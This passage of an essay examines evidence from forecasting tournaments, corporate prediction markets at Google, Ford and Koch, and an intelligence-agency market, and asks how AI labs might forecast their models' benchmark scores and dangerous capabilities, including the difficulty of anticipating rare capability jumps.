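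Only the training result isolates a change in method, because working in teams also gave people more information when members shared articles that others had missed. Sharing information would probably help at a lab too, where one group may have seen a practice score that another hasn't. But it would be hard to tell how much of the gain came from discussion and how much from the score.

The effect of training lasted through all four years of the tournament. People with probability training who worked alone scored 6–12% better than untrained people, although the course never took more than an hour. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and their forecasts were more accurate when they said they had compared the event with similar past ones. The part of the course on political knowledge showed no such benefit.

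The project put the best 2% of the first year's forecasters, the superforecasters, into five teams of 12, and they did far better than anyone else. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6. Their record shows that forecasting skill persists from one year to the next, as Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) also found in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. But because the project selected them for their first-year results, their record doesn't show how much an ordinary employee would improve by copying their habits.

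### Whether keeping score helps

People who want labs to forecast better often recommend recording predictions and scoring them. The tournament didn't isolate the effect of doing this, because every group could see its members' scores and a leader board. The table therefore compares only people who were already getting feedback.

The other evidence on score-keeping is mixed. In the later years of the tournament, returning forecasters did not do significantly better than newcomers, despite having seen a year of scores. People who revised their forecasts more often did better, but they may have been more diligent to begin with. Laboratory studies have found that feedback improves probability judgements. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues also note that weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who repeatedly get clear results, give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they call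 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

The tournament's forecasters were overconfident even with feedback. When they gave a probability of 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time. Forecasters can detect this kind of error from their scores and correct it by making fewer forecasts of 100%. Learning from a score why a particular forecast failed is much harder.

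### Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch

Some companies run prediction markets, in which employees trade on forecasts instead of writing them down. A share might pay 1 unit of play money if a product launches on time and nothing if it doesn't. If the share trades at 0.70, the market's forecast is a 70% chance of launching on time. An employee who thinks the chance is 90% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

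*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied three firms. Google let all its employees trade on its quarterly goals, such as the number of Gmail users. Ford invited staff in relevant departments to forecast weekly vehicle sales and the appeal of new car features. Koch Industries, which makes basic materials, hand-picked a small group to forecast prices, economic figures and politics.

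At Google, a trade needed both a buyer and a seller. Ford and Koch used an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade. A common version sets the price of a yes share at

price = 1 / (1 + e^(−(y − n)/b))

where y and n are the numbers of yes and no shares sold, and b controls how quickly the price moves. With b at 100, the price starts at 50% and reaches 70% once traders have bought 85 more yes shares than no shares. This lets a market work with only a few traders, and it may also be more accurate. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared the two designs in a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, and the automated version did better.

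The comparison used squared errors. The table gives the market's skill, with the experts' forecasts as the comparator:

| Firm | Traders | What the experts did | Market's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford (sales) | 902, including the features markets | Official sales forecasts | 0.26 |
| Google | 1,465 | Divided possible outcomes into equally likely ranges | 0.27 |
| Koch | 57 | Set ranges, or a level with an even chance of being passed | 0.08–0.09 |

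Squaring the errors makes the gains look larger than they are. A 26% cut in squared error means the typical miss was about 14% smaller. At Koch, the typical miss was only 4–5% smaller.

Ford provides the fairest test, because its experts forecast sales for a living and few of the traders could see the experts' forecasts. At Google and Koch, the traders could start from the experts' ranges and had up to a day to improve on them, so they would be expected to do somewhat better. Ford's result is also the least certain, because with only 78 forecasts, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Ford's experts also knew things that the traders had missed, since the best combination of the two forecasts gave the experts about a third of the weight.

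These comparisons are still closer to what a lab needs than most of the evidence about AI forecasts, because both sets of forecasts came from the company's own employees. They suggest that pooling employees' judgements can produce better forecasts than asking the person in charge.

#### Optimism and how it faded

Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about meeting project deadlines. After allowing for other biases, shares that paid out if a project finished on time were overpriced by about 24 percentage points. Prices for good outcomes also rose by 3–4 points after a 2% rise in Google's own stock, then fell back within days.

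People working on a project and their friends made about a tenth of the trades. They tended to bet on success and made no systematic profit, although they presumably knew the most about the project. Experienced engineers at headquarters who were not on the project were less optimistic and made more money. At an AI lab, the best forecasters of a model's capabilities may likewise be colleagues who didn't build it but can see its training results.

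The biases at Google and in Ford's sales markets had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied. Experienced traders bet against them, and people who lost money tended to stop trading. This kind of learning takes many rounds. Prices in Ford's features markets, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz could follow for only about two weeks, stayed badly wrong. Traders priced features with mixed support among employees as if they had a fair chance of pleasing focus groups, but almost none did.

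A company may not need a market to get most of these benefits. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, traders had to state a probability before each trade. These probabilities, when combined using a good formula, were at least as accurate as the market's prices. A lab with 30 cleared employees could therefore just ask them for probabilities and average the answers carefully.

### A market against intelligence reports

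US intelligence agencies have run a prediction market on a classified network, with several hundred regular participants. Researchers drew 99 questions from 41 analysts' reports and compared the reports' forecasts with the market's. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probability each report seemed to imply.

The probabilities taken from the reports were off by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for the market. Newer information explained only part of this gap. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for later events, the average error fell only to 39 points.

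But this was a poor test of markets against analysts. The readers had also given their own probabilities before opening each report, and a later reanalysis found that these were about as accurate as the market's. The probabilities they then inferred from the reports tended to follow their own opinions. The experiment may therefore mostly have measured how hard it is to extract a number from a written report.

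On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered, their readings of the same report differed by 50 points or more. Anthropic's "substantial probability" that its next model might need stronger safeguards is similarly open to interpretation. Even if a lab's forecasters know something valuable, readers may not be able to learn it from such a phrase.

### Why company markets lapse

Google has run two internal prediction markets. The first, Prophit, wound down after its founders left. Dan Schwarz created the current one, Gleangen, in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that it gathered over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees in about a year. Moderators had to fix badly worded questions, and there was little sign that executives used the forecasts.

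Senior managers did sometimes take notice of the first market. Google failed for six quarters to hire an executive for an important project, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. One of its leaders told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management then changed the plan and filled the post. The traders' warning was useful, but because it changed the outcome, a simple score would have penalised anyone who kept predicting failure.

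Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management closed or restricted a prediction market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. Managers may already know about the trouble and not want other staff to hear of it. They may also not want anyone to have a measure of failure before the product is released.

Accurate forecasts may still go unused. Schwarz, who later worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, writes in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) that the site has produced well-calibrated forecasts for over ten years with minimal effect on institutions.

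### Documented forecasting at AI companies

Google's prediction market is the largest documented forecasting programme inside a company that also builds leading AI models. Most of its questions concern company secrets, so outsiders can't score any predictions from it about those models.

The other documented examples are smaller or less formal. OpenAI registered forecasts of GPT-4's coding performance, and some of its staff reportedly bet on the Mathematical Olympiad result. Google DeepMind hired professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when models would pass its tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's old safety policy required informal forecasts, and METR has since seen the company's written forecasts of a future model's measurements. None of these companies has published a comparison of these forecasts with those of equally informed staff who did not follow the process.

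Schwarz counted dozens of public AI markets on the two largest betting sites, with about $25 million in trades, and considered them too poor to guide any decision. Many are bets on which company will have the best model in a given week, decided by users' votes.

### What carries over to a lab

The first difficulty is that labs have few independent questions. A lab might forecast 50 benchmark scores for each new model, but if the model turns out stronger than expected, it will probably beat most of the forecasts at once. When n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth only this many independent ones:

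n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Fifty forecasts about one model, with a correlation of 0.3, provide about as much information as 3 independent ones. This makes it hard for a lab to tell whether a training course works. If a course improved the lab's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18, about the same proportion as in the tournament, and the difference between trained and untrained staff typically varied by 0.10 per question by chance, the lab would need about 100 independent questions for the improvement to be twice its standard error. At 3 per model and four models a year, it would take over 30 models, or about eight years, before the lab could reliably tell that the course was working.

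Cowgill and Zitzewitz had the same problem at Google, with far more ordinary projects. They had hoped to choose at random which company goals would have a prediction market, to see whether having one changed the outcome, but dropped the plan because there were too few goals to detect any plausible effect.

A lab can get many more forecasting questions from its small training runs if staff predict the result of every experiment on a new data mixture or training method. They would usually have an answer long before the next flagship model was ready. Ford's traders got similar repeated practice by forecasting sales of the same six vehicle lines for 13 weeks. The lab would learn which employees are overconfident and whether a course helps them, but not whether they can forecast a model a thousand times larger.

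Forecasters can get fairly quick feedback on flagship models if they make their forecasts late in development. Anthropic released Mythos 5 nine weeks after Mythos Preview, which is less time than the average tournament question took to resolve. Forecasts made before training take longer to check, and some of the people who made them may have changed jobs by then. OpenAI's prediction of a full AI researcher in 2028 will resolve more than two years after it was made.

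Labs can forecast benchmark scores, which are clearer outcomes than most political events when the test and tools are fixed. Google made its goals easier to forecast by requiring each to include a number and usually a date. Safety thresholds are much less clear, and Anthropic has revised some of its thresholds within months. Intelligence agencies and Google both have administrators who settle disputes about wording, and a lab would need someone in that role who doesn't work on the model.

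Past results are a less reliable guide in AI than in car sales. The tournament's best-supported advice is to look at similar past cases, but a change in the training recipe can make last year's models a misleading comparison. Learning from mistakes can even make forecasts worse, because a forecaster who was too optimistic about one model may lower the next forecast just before a new method speeds up progress.

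Koch's market had only 57 traders and was well calibrated from the start, so a lab could preserve secrecy by limiting forecasting to people who already have access to the training results. Legal restrictions are harder to deal with. Google refused to run markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, partly because the forecasts could have become inside information. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, and a reliable internal forecast of its next model might also be inside information.

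Staff also have reasons to distort their forecasts. Google's prizes were $25–100 per active trader each quarter, and Ford's were $100 gift cards. Prizes this small are unlikely to matter much to someone who owns shares in an AI company or wants funding for a project. At Google, the people closest to a project were too optimistic about it. At a lab, the people closest to a model might overestimate its benchmark scores and underestimate its dangers, because a forecast of danger could lead to costly safeguards. Asking colleagues on other teams for forecasts, and keeping individual answers from managers, would reduce that pressure.

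### Why a rare jump is harder

In September 2011, forecasters in the tournament were asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as quiet weeks passed. This was sensible, but on 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on it, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

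A single question can illustrate how good forecasting habits fail to help, but it can't establish that training makes forecasts of surprising events worse. The course taught people to rely on base rates and to avoid predicting too much change. This is right on most questions, so their average score improves. On an event that breaks the pattern, the same habits make them more confident in the wrong answer.

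The average can hide this completely. Suppose a lab asks 100 yes-or-no questions, of which 99 are routine and one concerns an ability that no model has shown. Using the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score:

| | Routine questions | Probability given to the jump | Score on the jump | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.207 |
| After training | 0.18 | 3% | 0.94 | 0.188 |

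The jump happens, and the forecasters were even less prepared for it after training than before. Their overall score still improved by 9%.

Asking many questions about possible jumps would help, but only up to a point. Suppose current models lack 100 abilities, and the next model will gain five of them. A forecaster who has studied earlier generations and gives each ability a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.048 (lower is better). A second forecaster gives ten abilities a 40% chance each, and four of them appear. She gives the other 90 a 1% chance each, and one of them appears. Her score is 0.034. The scores differ by only 0.014, but only the second set of forecasts helps the lab decide which dangers to prepare for.

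These two forecasters differ in what statisticians call resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. In the tournament, training and teamwork improved both resolution and calibration. But those forecasters could read the news, and a team that shared articles soon knew more than its members had known separately. There may be no equivalent news about an ability that every existing model lacks. The second forecaster would need experimental evidence, such as scores on the separate steps of a task or on problems made easier with hints. Good forecasting practice could then help her decide how much weight to give it.

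Schwarz finds public prediction markets useful for monitoring known risks but not for detecting new ones, because a story must already be large to attract enough traders. A week before the Omicron variant of COVID-19 hit, traders on one site gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a level they then passed. In an interview with Collier in *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz says that such markets are almost by construction unable to give early warning. A lab can pay its staff to answer obscure questions without waiting for a crowd, but they can still answer only the questions they are given.
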